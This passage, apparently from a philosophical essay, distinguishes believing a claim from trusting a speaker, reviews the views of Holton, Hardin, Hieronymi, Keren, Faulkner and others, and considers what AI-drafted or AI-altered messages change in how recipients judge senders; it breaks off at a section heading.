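# Trusting a speaker and believing a claim: the distinction and what it shows about AI-mediated communication

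## Believing a claim, trusting a speaker, and messages made with AI

Believing a claim means taking it to be true. Trusting a speaker is an attitude towards the person who made the claim, and that person can betray those who trust them. The two usually go together, because people tend to believe those they trust, and English often uses one verb for both. Philosophers who study testimony, the way people learn facts from what others tell them, distinguish the two. The difference now matters in practice too, because AI systems draft emails, polish prose and alter faces and voices in messages that people send each other. Such a tool might change what the recipient thinks of the sender, the message, both or neither.

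Suppose Ruth emails her colleague Martin that the quarterly report is ready. Martin may believe that the report is ready. He may also believe that Ruth is honest and knows whether it is ready. He may rely on the report, for instance by promising it to a client for that afternoon. And he may trust Ruth, in which case a lie from her would feel like a betrayal.

Belief in the claim is about a report, while the belief that Ruth is honest and well informed is about a person. Psychologists study beliefs of the second kind by asking people to rate how honest, competent or well-meaning someone seems, and they usually call these judgements perceived trustworthiness. On the philosopher Richard Holton's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses, a person relies on something happening when they plan around the supposition that it will, even if they have doubts. Most philosophers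 think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier, writing in 1986, distinguished the two by how people respond to failure. Trust can end in betrayal, but mere reliance can end only in disappointment, as when an alarm clock does not ring. Trust is also usually tied to a task, so Martin can trust Ruth to tell him the truth about reports without trusting her to look after his children.

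### Changing the email

Small changes to the story show that the four are distinct. Suppose Ruth has said before that work was finished when it wasn't, and Martin no longer takes her word for it. He opens the shared folder and finds the report complete. He now believes what her email says, but not because she said it. Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, makes this difference between believing the statement and believing the speaker central to his account of testimony. Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something openly takes responsibility for its truth, and so offers a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence, such as the finished report in the folder.

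Martin could even treat the email that way. He might have noticed that Ruth's announcements prove right nine times in ten and set his confidence accordingly. Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, compares this attitude to reading a thermometer and adds that it is liable to make the speaker resentful. Ruth might resent it because she expected Martin to take her word, and he relied on her track record instead.

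Now suppose Ruth is scrupulous and usually well informed, but Martin has the file open and sees that its fourth chapter is blank. He concludes that she has mixed up two reports. His opinion of her is unchanged, but he does not believe her claim. He can hold both attitudes because his general opinion of Ruth does not settle whether she is right about this report. If he thought that she was honest and knew the state of this particular report when she wrote, he could hardly reject what she told him. He could also keep his opinion of her and doubt the claim if he came to suspect that she did not write the email.

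Reliance doesn't require belief. Suppose Martin's client meeting starts in ten minutes, he has no time to check whether the report is finished, and the only alternative is to cancel. He thinks the chances are about even that it is, and he goes in and promises it anyway. Faulkner points out that reliance can be a person's least bad option, whereas trusting is always voluntary. *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, also by Faulkner, classes dependence that a person would have avoided, given the choice, as merely relying. Belief without reliance is also very common, as when Martin believes the report is ready, has no use for it, and archives the email.

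He might also believe the claim, think well of Ruth and plan around her without trusting her in Baier's sense. Faulkner gives the example of someone who arrives at work without keys, counting on a colleague who always comes in early. One morning the colleague stays away. The worker is locked out but has no complaint, because the colleague never committed to coming in early. The worker trusted *that* the colleague was at work without trusting the colleague *to be* there. Martin's reliance on Ruth could be the same, if he counts only on her habit of finishing reports by the first Monday of the month.

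The difference between trusting a speaker and believing a claim is clearest when nothing goes wrong. Suppose Ruth never looked at the report and wrote "ready" just to get the question off her desk, but by luck the report was ready. Martin's belief is true, his plans work and the client is pleased, but he will still feel let down if he later finds out that she guessed. Faulkner uses a case like this to argue that trusting someone for the truth means relying on them to take care to get it right, as well as to say true things.

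Philosophers disagree about whether trust can exist without belief. Suppose Ruth, a trainee, has missed her last two deadlines, and Martin decides to take her word without checking, hoping that she will live up to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* calls this therapeutic trust and presents it as a possible counterexample to doxastic accounts, on which trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it. A defender of those accounts can answer that Martin is only hopeful, like someone who lends £100 to a relative who has a terrible record of repaying and whom they stopped trusting years ago. The example is also weaker if Martin resembles parents who lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse. Such parents are arguably open to disappointment more than to betrayal, and openness to betrayal was supposed to distinguish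 trust from reliance.

Holton and Russell Hardin disagree on this issue. Holton treats trust as a stance that a person can decide to take without necessarily believing that the other person will do what they are trusted to do. Hardin treats it as a judgement that the other person has reasons of their own to take one's interests into account. On Hardin's view, Martin's trust in Ruth is itself a belief about her, though a more specific one than the belief that she is honest and knows about the report.

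### One verb for several attitudes

Ordinary speech does little to separate these things. People say that they trust the ice to hold or trust that the car will start. Faulkner calls this the predictive sense of "trust", meaning reliance together with a belief about how things will turn out. If someone asked Martin why he accepted Ruth's email, he would naturally answer "I trusted her". He could be describing a belief about her honesty, a plan he had made or a readiness to feel betrayed. A review of Moran's *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews begins with a similar everyday case, in which a friend says that a shop closes early and the hearer both believes her and changes plans.

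Some theorists have a reason for using "trust" broadly. They hold what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which people trust whenever they see the risk of relying on someone as low, and trust involves nothing more. Critics object that this erases the difference between trusting a colleague and relying on an alarm clock.

The same looseness appears in questionnaires, where it is more misleading because readers of a study see the word "trust" in the summary but seldom the question behind it. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 people short videos of strangers telling true or invented stories. After each video they asked whether the speaker was lying, how confident the viewer was, and "How trustworthy does the person in the video seem?" They report the answers to the last question as interpersonal trust, but in this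 report's terms the question measures perceived trustworthiness. The speakers had recorded their stories for a research database and had promised the viewers nothing, so it is hard to see how a viewer could have felt betrayed by one of them.

The paper separates trust from belief, and its questions allow one to change without the other. For example, viewers rated speakers who appeared as avatars less trustworthy but believed them about as often. The paper defines trust as a "relational, affective stance toward a speaker" and cites both Holton and Hardin for this definition, but Hardin's account does not describe such a stance.

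*PaperTok* (2026), a study of short AI-made videos about research, uses the word "trust" even more broadly. One question let respondents answer that knowing about the AI made them trust "the video content" less. Another asked how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the use of AI for science communication". The first question concerns trust in a set of claims and the second trust in a practice, and neither concerns trust in a person. A respondent could sensibly distrust the practice, believe the video and have no view about the scientist whose work it described.

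### Messages that AI helps to make

The standard definition of AI-mediated communication, from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), is communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Email and telephones carry messages without composing them, so earlier research on communication through computers assumed that a message expressed its sender's choices and that the recipient took it that way. Either assumption may be wrong when software chooses some of the words.

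Hancock and colleagues sort these tools by how much they change a message, what medium they work in, what they are used for, how closely the sender supervises them, and whether they work for the sender or the receiver. A spelling checker might correct one word in Ruth's email. She might pick "Yes, all done!" from a row of suggested replies, or type "tell Martin report finished" and let a language model write four courteous sentences. An assistant with access to her files might detect a completed document and write to Martin while she is asleep, so she may not know the message exists. Software can also work for Martin, by reducing her email to a line in a summary of his inbox or supposedly detecting whether she is lying.

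Suggested replies were the early mass-market example, and Hancock and colleagues noted that Gmail's tended to be more cheerful than people are. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes language models as the next step, since they write longer messages and adapt to the conversation. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reports that people now use them to make their messages more concise, professional or friendly, and are tempted to hand over emotionally difficult writing such as apologies and condolences. Messages rewritten this way may be hard to tell from one another. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tests whether everyday rewriting weakens the habits of sentence rhythm, punctuation and function-word use that let a computer identify a writer.

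AI-mediated communication also includes changes to sound and images. Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams offer background replacement, skin smoothing, gaze correction and avatars that resemble the speaker. Lecture slides by Mor Naaman, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 definition, also list audio filters that shift a speaker's accent.

Recipients often have to guess whether any of this has happened, because senders often do not mention it. They may guess high. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked 765 Americans about tools that alter text, voice or video. Respondents rated the likelihood that other people would use these tools at 71 out of 100, and the likelihood that they would use them themselves at 40.

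### A message sent through AI and a conversation with AI

All of these cases have a person at the other end. Hancock and colleagues exclude exchanges with Siri or Alexa from their definition because those assistants represent no other individual. They also exclude news feeds and email filters, which affect what people see but don't communicate on anyone's behalf. The definition would include a political candidate's use of a bot to talk to thousands of voters, however little the candidate had to do with any single conversation.

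Whether software is an agent or a mediator depends on the role it plays, not on the product. Purcell and colleagues give ChatGPT and Alexa as examples of AI as agent, in contrast to AI as mediator. But Ruth can ask ChatGPT to explain an accounting rule, then paste its explanation into an email to Martin under her own name, which makes it a mediated message. Martin can hold Ruth to account for the explanation, whereas she had no sender to hold to account when she read it in ChatGPT. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) describes a similar split in the research. Researchers on AI-mediated communication have studied how AI changes people's judgements of an author, but much less is known about how users judge an assistant built into a platform when they first meet it there.

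A person can believe a chatbot's answer, rate its accuracy and plan around it. Whether they can also trust the chatbot, in the sense in which trust can be betrayed, is disputed. Jones wrote in 1996 that machinery can only be relied on, but allowed that "agents, natural or artificial" can be trusted.

Behind an AI-mediated message there is always a person the recipient could trust, and sometimes an institution names that person. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and a student. Nine of the teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson planning, but eleven did not use AI to encourage students or support them emotionally. A teacher who sends AI-drafted feedback remains answerable for it. When asked to consider whether teachers should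 disclose their use of AI, participants took disclosure to be about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Whether the teacher reviewed it is a question about the sender's care, which Ruth's lucky guess lacked.

When AI mediates a message between two people, which of the four changes, and which should? Martin might begin to doubt that the report is ready. He might still believe it but think less of Ruth for not writing to him herself. Or he might plan his afternoon as before but no longer feel that a false message would be a betrayal by her. In 2020, Hancock and colleagues described two possibilities. Recipients who know that software shapes wording might stop drawing conclusions about the sender from it, or they might still hold the sender responsible, much as readers blame a writer and not the spelling checker for a misspelt word.

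Experiments and observation can establish which of these reactions people have. Whether the reactions are justified also depends on what Ruth did before the message went out, and on whether Martin's trust in her is a stance he takes or a judgement he makes about her reasons.

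## Holton: trust as a stance one can decide to take

Holton set out his view of trust in a 1994 paper, *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*. Its two main claims are that people can sometimes decide to trust, and that when they decide to trust someone to tell the truth, they may end up with a belief they could never have decided to hold.

Holton starts with an exercise from drama classes. One student stands inside a circle of classmates, shuts her eyes and lets them spin her until she has lost her bearings. Then she falls, with her arms by her sides and her knees straight, and her classmates are supposed to catch her. Just before she falls, it feels to her as though she is deciding whether to trust them. Holton takes this feeling at face value. He thinks she can decide to trust them even if she is very unsure that anyone will catch her.

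His other example is a shopkeeper who discovers that her new employee has a recent conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to trust him with the till. She might do so in the hope of drawing him back into the moral community, or because she thinks employers ought to treat staff this way. Neither reason is evidence that he won't steal.

Most philosophers agree that nobody can believe something simply by choosing to, or because believing it would do some good. So the shopkeeper cannot come to believe that her employee is honest just because her belief would help him reform. If she can still decide to trust him for that reason, then trusting him to be honest does not require believing that he will be. On Hardin's view, her decision must be something other than trust.

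### What trust adds to reliance

Holton agrees with Baier that trust is reliance plus something else. Baier proposed that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards oneself. Holton thinks that this is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. A confidence trickster who claims to have lost his wallet relies on a kind stranger's goodwill, since the trick will not work without it, but he does not trust the stranger. Parents who have separated on bad terms may trust each other to look after the children without relying on any goodwill between them. Baier could answer the example of the parents by widening the goodwill to include the children, but this would not answer the example of the trickster, who relies on goodwill towards himself.

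Holton looks instead at the attitude of the person who relies on someone. People can rely on human behaviour just as a farmer relies on spring rain. The worker without keys relied in this way on a colleague's habit of coming in early. Trusting a person involves relying on them and regarding them as someone who could let you down.

Holton borrows this attitude from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson pointed out that people respond to one another with resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness, which he called the reactive attitudes. These all presuppose that the other person is responsible for what they do. Someone who has them, or is ready to have them, takes the participant stance. The alternative is to see a person objectively, as something to manage, treat or train. A nurse might see a delirious patient this way, and not resent the patient's insults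 as she would a friend's.

Holton defines trust as reliance from the participant stance. Someone who trusts relies on a person to do something and is ready to feel betrayed if let down and grateful if not. Neither feeling has to occur, and a person whose friends never fail them may trust for years without feeling betrayed. People can also take the participant stance without trusting, as when they resent an enemy on whom they would never rely. The trickster does not trust the stranger, because if the stranger walks on, the trickster may be disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed.

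"Betrayal" is a strong word for a colleague's failure to post a letter. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, says philosophers have to use it in a somewhat technical sense, since in ordinary speech people are betrayed only in matters of some importance. She still thinks that having one's trust disappointed differs in kind from having mere reliance disappointed, even over small things.

The stance also gives people reasons for trusting that they would not have for relying on an object. Holton imagines two people climbing together. One needs help with a move and can take either the rope or the other climber's hand, which may be equally secure. Taking the hand means trusting a companion, which brings the two a little closer, and the climber may value that. This reason does not depend on which is more likely to hold, so a theory that explains trust only by estimates of reliability would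 leave it out.

Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, a survey that opens a collection on trust and knowledge, notes that Carolyn McLeod and Katherine Hawley both think a readiness for these feelings is not enough to turn reliance into trust. In a 2017 essay with Jacopo Domenicucci, Holton himself put less weight on betrayal, and the two argued that trusting a person is more basic than trusting a person to do something. They compare trusting a person to love and friendship, according to *Trust within Limits*, which itself proposes that people trust one another within particular domains. "I trust you" does sound complete in a way that "I rely on you" doesn't. Holton's later view fits the climbers well, since the one who takes the hand is thinking about the companion more than about the move.

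### Doubt and conviction

A person can trust someone while doubting that they will come through, but not while convinced that they won't. Holton says of reliance in general that the person relying does not need to believe that the other will do it, but does "need to lack the belief that you will fail". The student in the circle can trust her classmates to catch her even if she has no idea whether they will. But if she is sure that they will step aside, she cannot trust them to catch her, however much she would like to.

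Holton's reason is that a person's plans have to be consistent. If she relies on her classmates to catch her when she falls, she plans on the supposition that they will. She can do this even if she has doubts, just as someone who isn't sure that a train will run can still ask a friend to meet it. But if she is convinced that she will hit the floor, she will plan for that by putting out a hand, bending her knees or refusing to fall, and none of these is consistent with planning to be caught.

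She might let herself fall all the same. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, imagines someone who falls expecting nobody to catch her, because she thinks the others will feel guilty and treat her better afterwards. This looks like trust from the outside but isn't. Frost-Arnold uses the example against Holton, who describes trust as a kind of acting-as-if and compares the decision to fall with that of an unbeliever in a strict religious society who decides to act as a believer would. The comparison is poor, because the unbeliever may be pretending. Elsewhere in his paper, though, Holton makes the distinction Frost-Arnold wants. He writes that someone who feigns belief in God doesn't make plans with an eye to the Day of Judgement, but works the pretence into their plans instead.

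Dormandy questions whether being convinced that someone will let you down rules out trusting them. In one of her examples, a father leaves his teenage daughter in charge of the house for the weekend to teach her to be trustworthy, although he thinks she will probably wreck it. In the other, a climber is dangling from a cliff and the only person within reach is a bitter enemy. The climber thinks the enemy will probably let go, but trusts them in blind hope. Dormandy claims only that these are hard to dismiss as cases of trust.

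Neither case is a clear counterexample to Holton. A person can think that something will probably happen without believing that it will, as when the holder of one of three raffle tickets thinks she will probably lose. The father may not be relying on his daughter in Holton's sense. If he expects the weekend to teach her something even if she wrecks the house, his plan doesn't suppose that she will look after it. The climber's plan does suppose that the enemy will pull, but the climber has no alternative. Faulkner holds that trust is voluntary, so he would call this reliance, not trust.

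### Is trust without belief full trust?

Hieronymi accepts Holton's distinction between trust and reliance and agrees that the student can do something that people reasonably call deciding to trust, but she denies that it is the best example of trust. In her view, the student may conclude in the moment before the fall that her classmates will catch her. Hieronymi calls this full-fledged trust. Or the student may be unable to reach a conclusion and let herself fall for some other reason, such as the good of the class. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, because the student puts her safety in her classmates' hands while doubting them.

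Fear is one way to tell belief from doubt. A student who believes her classmates will catch her may still be afraid, but she can dismiss the fear as irrational and remind herself that people always catch each other in this game. If she is in doubt, her fear reflects her own considered view of the situation, and she can only tell herself that falling is worth the risk.

To show that the doubt matters, Hieronymi describes two people who agree to meet for dinner. One of them later learns that the other's friends are going out that night to celebrate a promotion. She no longer knows whether he will come, but she goes to the restaurant and waits. When he arrives, she tells him about her doubts and how she overcame them. Hieronymi thinks he will be less impressed by her decision to "trust" him than troubled by her lack of trust.

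Frost-Arnold doesn't share this intuition. She thinks it would be just as natural for the dinner guest to apologise for giving his host cause to doubt him and thank her for trusting him anyway. Perhaps the reaction depends on his record. Hieronymi grants that if he had stood his host up several times before, people would say she had decided to trust him, but thinks they would say so because entrusting is the most anyone could then expect. The shopkeeper's employee has a bad record too, because of his conviction, so he has less reason than the dinner guest to resent his employer's doubts and more reason to be grateful.

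Another of Hieronymi's examples is harder for Holton to answer. Someone tells a friend a secret, and the friend gives it away. In one version the person had complete confidence in the friend. In the other they had doubts but shared the secret to build up the friendship. The secret and the wrong are the same, but Hieronymi thinks the betrayal is worse in the first version because there was more trust to betray. In the second, the person can at least reflect that they knowingly took a risk. The example is persuasive, and it suggests that trust comes in degrees that track belief. But the doubting person has been betrayed too, and can blame the friend. Hieronymi allows for this by recognising a more liberal sense of "trust", in which people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. Holton's examples show that people can decide to trust in this sense, but not that they can decide to have the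 confidence Hieronymi describes.

Hieronymi also doubts that trust is a stance people can adopt for any reason that makes it worth adopting. People can imagine world peace or suppose something for the sake of argument on demand, but trust does not seem to work that way. People who are trusted take the trust to reveal what the other person thinks of them. If people could trust at will, they could trust insincerely, but she thinks only expressions of trust can be insincere.

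This raises a problem for one of the shopkeeper's reasons for trusting her employee, the hope of reforming him. In *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, Faulkner discusses Montaigne, who gave a servant full charge of his purse and thought that such reckless trust obliged the man to be honest. Faulkner observes that the obligation would vanish if Montaigne had handed over the purse only to make the servant behave, because the servant has to take the gesture as a sign that his master thinks well of him. Similarly, the shopkeeper's trust is unlikely to reform her employee if he finds out that reforming him was its whole purpose. Faulkner also imagines a shopkeeper who hands over the till while making it plain she thinks the man will steal again. The employee could admit that she has grounds for her suspicion and still resent it, because she has chosen to rely on him and ought to do it trustingly.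 Faulkner concludes that she was free to take a different attitude, which is Holton's point.

In *Trust and Belief*, Keren finds a gap in Holton's definition. An employer leaves a worker alone with the till and switches on the CCTV camera. Keren says that she does not really trust him, even if she thinks he is honest and watches him only as a precaution. Yet the definition does not exclude this case, since she relies on him and could be ready to feel betrayed if he stole.

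Keren adds the condition that people who trust see themselves as having a reason not to take precautions. He calls this a preemptive reason, a term from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain authority. An officer's order gives a soldier a reason to do something and a reason to set aside his own view of whether it is a good idea. Likewise, an employer who trusts her worker has a reason to disregard the considerations that would otherwise lead her to turn on the camera. An employer who merely forgets the camera because the new worker makes her nervous isn't trusting. Holton could accept this condition and still count the shopkeeper as trusting, provided that she leaves the camera off for the right reason.

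Keren thinks the right reason has to come from a belief about the worker. He describes a sergeant whose captain orders him to act as if he trusted Private Smith. The order gives the sergeant a reason not to take precautions, but he may not trust Smith at all. In another example, Mrs Barnes, who has always doubted her faithful husband, learns in counselling to behave like a trusting wife and even to feel optimistic about him. Deep down she still has grave doubts and thinks they are justified. If Mr Barnes found out, he could complain that she didn't trust him, and it would be absurd for her to reply that she did.

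Mrs Barnes is close to the conviction that Holton already excludes, whereas the shopkeeper has decided only to trust her employee with the till. But Keren's reply to cases of therapeutic trust does apply to the shopkeeper. Parents who trust an unreliable daughter in order to make her more reliable presumably believe that she has some goodwill and will respond to their trust, and so believe that she is trustworthy to a degree. If the shopkeeper hopes to draw her employee back into the moral community, she presumably believes that he is open to it. Holton's example still works as a case of trust without the belief that the employee will be honest, but it is much weaker as a case of trust without any favourable belief about him. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, instead treats trust of this sort as having different norms from ordinary trust.

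### Taking a friend's word

Trusting someone to tell the truth looks like a problem for Holton, because it is very hard to trust someone in this way without believing them. Judith Baker pressed this point in *Trust and Rationality* (1987). She considers a friend who is accused of a crime and says she is innocent. The friend wants to be believed, and Baker thinks that someone who merely acted as if she were innocent would let her down. On Baker's view, treating trust as something short of real belief turns it into a kind of pretence. It also misses what surprises outsiders, that the friends go on seriously believing in her innocence while the evidence against her mounts. Instead of concluding that trust is something other than belief, Baker suggested that philosophers should reconsider their standards for rational belief.

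Holton agrees that the friends must really believe her. When we trust a friend, he writes, "we do not simply act as if we believe what they say". His solution is that the friends trust the accused woman to speak knowledgeably and sincerely. They can decide to do this without believing that she will, just as the drama student can decide to trust her classmates to catch her without believing that they will. When the accused woman then says that she is innocent, her friends come to believe it because they are trusting her to speak knowledgeably and sincerely, not because they decided to believe it.

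If Martin decides to trust Ruth when she says the quarterly report is ready, he will end up believing that it is. He does not need to believe beforehand that she is honest and well informed. So in Holton's main examples, people trust someone without believing that the person is reliable. Holton offers no case of someone who trusts a speaker to tell the truth but remains undecided about what she has told them.

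Holton can easily explain the reverse case, believing a claim without trusting the speaker. A listener can treat the speaker as what he calls an indicator, a source of information like a measuring device, and rely on them only as far as the evidence supports it. Even a confused speaker can be an indicator, as in Keren's example of someone whose testimony is muddled so systematically that a listener can work out the truth from it. Martin treats Ruth as an indicator when he goes by her track record. He could treat her email that way if he learnt that software had written it. He would rely on her without taking the participant stance towards her, and if the email turned out to be wrong he would revise his estimate of her.

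### Can a decision lead to a belief?

Hieronymi thinks that Holton's account of the accused friend fails. In the circle, a student who remains in doubt can still decide whether to fall, and the good of the class can be her reason. Someone who remains in doubt about a friend's innocence has no such decision to make, because trusting the friend here just is believing her. Holton has to say that the decision to trust causes the belief. But then someone who reflects on the belief will see that it came from a process unconnected to its truth, and a reasonable person who sees this will give the belief up. Holton anticipates this worry and replies that practical reasons sometimes have implications for what it is rational to believe. Hieronymi agrees, but thinks the result would be irrational in this case. In her view, those in doubt can at most give the friend the benefit of the doubt and act as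 if she were innocent.

Keren raises a similar objection and adds another. Trusting a friend's word always involves believing it, so Holton needs trust to produce belief every time, and a tendency to do so isn't enough. Other states of mind produce beliefs less dependably; people can fear a dog without believing that it is dangerous. If trusting a speaker includes believing that she is trustworthy, both problems disappear. Her word is then good evidence for what she says, and a listener who believes her can see why.

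Keren again appeals to preemptive reasons to avoid turning the friend into an indicator. A speaker who says "take my word for it" gives the listener evidence together with a reason not to weigh the rest of the evidence himself. She could not then criticise him for failing to weigh the rest, but someone who had merely handed over a good piece of evidence could. Keren supports this with the case of Tim and Tom, who both have to diagnose the same patient. Each could examine the patient and use the other's opinion as a check. But they could not both knowingly base their diagnoses on trust in each other, because then neither diagnosis would rest on anything about the patient. Keren argues that Holton cannot explain this, since two people can take the participant stance towards each other at the same time. This is a good argument for preemptive reasons, but less clearly one for belief in trustworthiness,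 since Faulkner points out that accounts of trust without belief can include preemptive reasons too.

Hieronymi also needs to explain how trusting a friend differs from treating the friend as an indicator, and she is more open about the difficulty. If she believes her friend only because the friend is usually right, the friend cannot betray her. Believing that the friend is trustworthy isn't quite enough either, since a trickster could believe that of his victim. She tentatively suggests that trusting someone involves relying on their reasons in something like the way we rely on our own when we know what we will do. Someone who has decided to go to a lecture at noon expects to be there because of her reasons for going, not because she has studied her habits. In trusting someone, one relies above all on the reason they have because one is counting on them. Hieronymi calls the suggestion very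 sketchy, but she and Holton agree that evidence of a speaker's reliability does not amount to trust.

Frost-Arnold avoids the problem by denying that trusting a friend's word requires believing it. She proposes that trust involves taking "she will do it" as a premise in one's planning, because one either believes it or accepts it. She takes the notion of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Belief aims at truth, isn't under a person's direct control, and doesn't vary with the setting, whereas people can accept something for practical reasons and in some settings but not others. Bratman's example is a chair and a ladder that someone thinks equally likely to be sound. He takes it for granted that the chair will hold him, but checks the ladder before climbing it, because a mistake there would have worse consequences.

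Frost-Arnold applies this to a case that Bratman credits to Michael Dummett. A man's close friend insists that he is innocent of a terrible crime, despite strong evidence against him. Out of loyalty, the man takes his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party and invites him, though he would not take it for granted if he were on the jury. Frost-Arnold counts the invitation as trust rather than pretence, because the host is planning from the premise that his friend is innocent, not trying to keep up appearances. She keeps Holton's limit on trust, since she thinks people cannot accept that someone will succeed, and plan on it, when the evidence that they will fail is overwhelming. In *The cognitive attitude of rational trust* (2014), she defends the proposal against the charges that it confuses trust with a pretence of trust and cannot explain why making back-up plans is rational.

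Acceptance fits the shopkeeper's case very well, because she can plan her day on the premise that the till is safe and still decline to bet on it. It fits the accused friend's case much less well. Keren objects that someone who accepts a friend's word in one setting can say in another that they don't know whether it is true, and that this is not what speakers want when they ask for trust. A friend on trial would probably be glad of the dinner, but if she learnt that her host regarded her guilt as an open question, she would think he had not taken her word. Baker seems to be right about this case, and Holton was right to agree with her.

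Faulkner accepts both that we believe what the friend says and that trust is not itself a belief. On his account, people who trust a speaker think well of her, presuming that she will see their dependence on her as a reason to tell the truth and will act on that reason. A presumption is less answerable to evidence than a belief, so it can last for a while without support and even against contrary evidence. But it can still make believing the speaker reasonable. If she knows the truth and tells it because she sees that her listener needs to know, the presumption is correct and leads to a true belief. If she is lying, the listener's belief is unjustified, though still reasonable from the listener's point of view. Faulkner therefore rejects Hieronymi's claim that a belief based on trust must be unstable unless the listener first believes that the speaker is trustworthy.

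He also argues that the accused friend is a problem for the view that trust involves belief. On that view, people can trust only for the kinds of reasons for which they can believe, so they should be unable to trust a friend's word when the balance of evidence points to her guilt. But it is easy to imagine someone doing so, and Faulkner notes that Hollywood relies on such plots. Hieronymi can't redescribe these cases as entrusting, because the friend is asking for belief. *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* gives a real example. Peter Hyman said he believed O. J. Simpson when Simpson told him, before the trial and in the face of the evidence, that he had not killed Nicole. The example shows that people do believe friends against the evidence, but not that they are reasonable to do so, and a defender of belief accounts could say that Hyman's loyalty affected how he weighed the evidence.

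Faulkner's defence helps Holton with only some of his cases. The presumption is a favourable view of the speaker, so it can support belief when people trust a friend because they think well of her. But Holton's shopkeeper may trust because employers ought to, and the drama student because it is good for the class. Such reasons are enough for handing over the till or falling backwards, but Hieronymi's objection still applies to the idea that they could lead to a stable belief in what someone has said. If Martin takes a struggling trainee's word only because managers ought to encourage trainees, he can plan on the report being finished and be ready to feel let down if it isn't, but he will probably still wonder whether it is.

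## Hardin: trust as a judgement about another person's interests

According to the political theorist Russell Hardin, a manager who is still unsure of a trainee's word trusts her only as far as he expects her to keep it. He may have excellent reasons for encouraging trainees, but those reasons are not evidence of whether this one has finished the report, so they cannot add to his trust. Hardin developed this view over more than a decade, most fully in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002).

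In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) starts from the reasons people have for keeping faith with each other. He describes two people in an ongoing relationship who regularly do things for each other. One of them is quite sure that the other values the relationship and wants it to continue. She can therefore expect him to look after her interests, since neglecting them would put the relationship at risk. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, because her interests have become part of his own. Hardin claims only that the other person has a strong interest in coming through, not that he will never let her down or that she must believe he never will.

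Two people can want the same thing without either encapsulating the other's interests. Suppose Ruth's bonus depends on finishing the quarterly report. Martin wants it finished too, but Ruth would finish it even if Martin left the company, so he can count on her without trusting her in Hardin's sense. If she finishes it partly because she wants to keep working with Martin and knows he needs it for a client, he can trust her to do it. *The Conditions of Trust* (Pope, 2024) quotes Hardin's requirement that the two people's interests be compatible "at least in part for this reason", meaning because the trusted person values the relationship.

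The reason need not be selfish, despite the word "interest". Cook, in *Trust in Society*, explains that someone may take another person's interests into account because they care about that person's welfare, so Hardin's account covers mothers and children as well as business partners. It leaves out people who help purely because it is the right thing to do, though Cook thinks many apparent cases of this are closer to encapsulated interest.

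On Hardin's account, we always trust someone to do a particular thing. According to Cook, Hardin thinks "A trusts B" makes little sense unless it stands for a list of such things. Holton, in his later work with Domenicucci, took the opposite view.

### An expectation that evidence should govern

Hardin classes trust with knowledge and belief. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) quotes Hardin's 2002 book (pp. 7 and 10), where he calls trust "a cognitive notion" and writes, "The declarations 'I believe you are trustworthy' and 'I trust you' are equivalent." Pope quotes page 31, where Hardin describes trust as "simply an epistemological, evidentiary matter". If so, trust can be wrong in the ways a belief can. It is mistaken if the other person is not trustworthy, and unreasonable if the person trusting had no good evidence that the other was.

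It also follows that people can't decide to trust, since they can't decide what to expect. Hardin discusses therapeutic trust on pages 73 to 75 of the book. As Pope presents the argument, the truster either wrongly believes that the other person is already trustworthy or merely hopes for the best, which isn't trust. On this view, Holton's shopkeeper is taking a risk and hoping it turns out well.

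Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, assesses trust by the evidence the truster has. He objects to theories that start from the objective risks and benefits of trusting, because people have to choose with the knowledge they have. Two people with different histories may therefore reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same stranger. Hardin adds that someone with bad early experiences may trust less and so miss opportunities that would have benefited both sides.

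Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation without restricting what the expectation could be based on. Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, quoted in *The practice of trust*, is that we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. By that definition Martin trusts Ruth if he thinks her bonus will make her finish the report, whereas for Hardin he trusts her only if he thinks she has reasons to take account of him.

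Hardin's account easily explains how trusting a speaker leads to believing a claim, which was the hardest question for Holton. If Martin thinks that Ruth knows whether the report is ready, and expects her to tell him the truth because she values working with him, her email is good evidence that it is ready. He doesn't have to decide separately to trust her, and he can defend the basis for his belief.

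Martin is harder to distinguish from someone who treats Ruth as an indicator. Their evidence differs, since that person goes by her record of being right nine times in ten, while Martin goes by her reasons for being honest with him in particular. But Ruth might not like this much better. If Martin told her that he believed her because she had too much to lose by falling out with him, she could fairly reply that he hadn't taken her word for anything. The complaint has less force if she wants to avoid falling out because she values his friendship, but even then Martin would be treating the friendship as evidence.

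### Why Hardin thinks other theories are about trustworthiness

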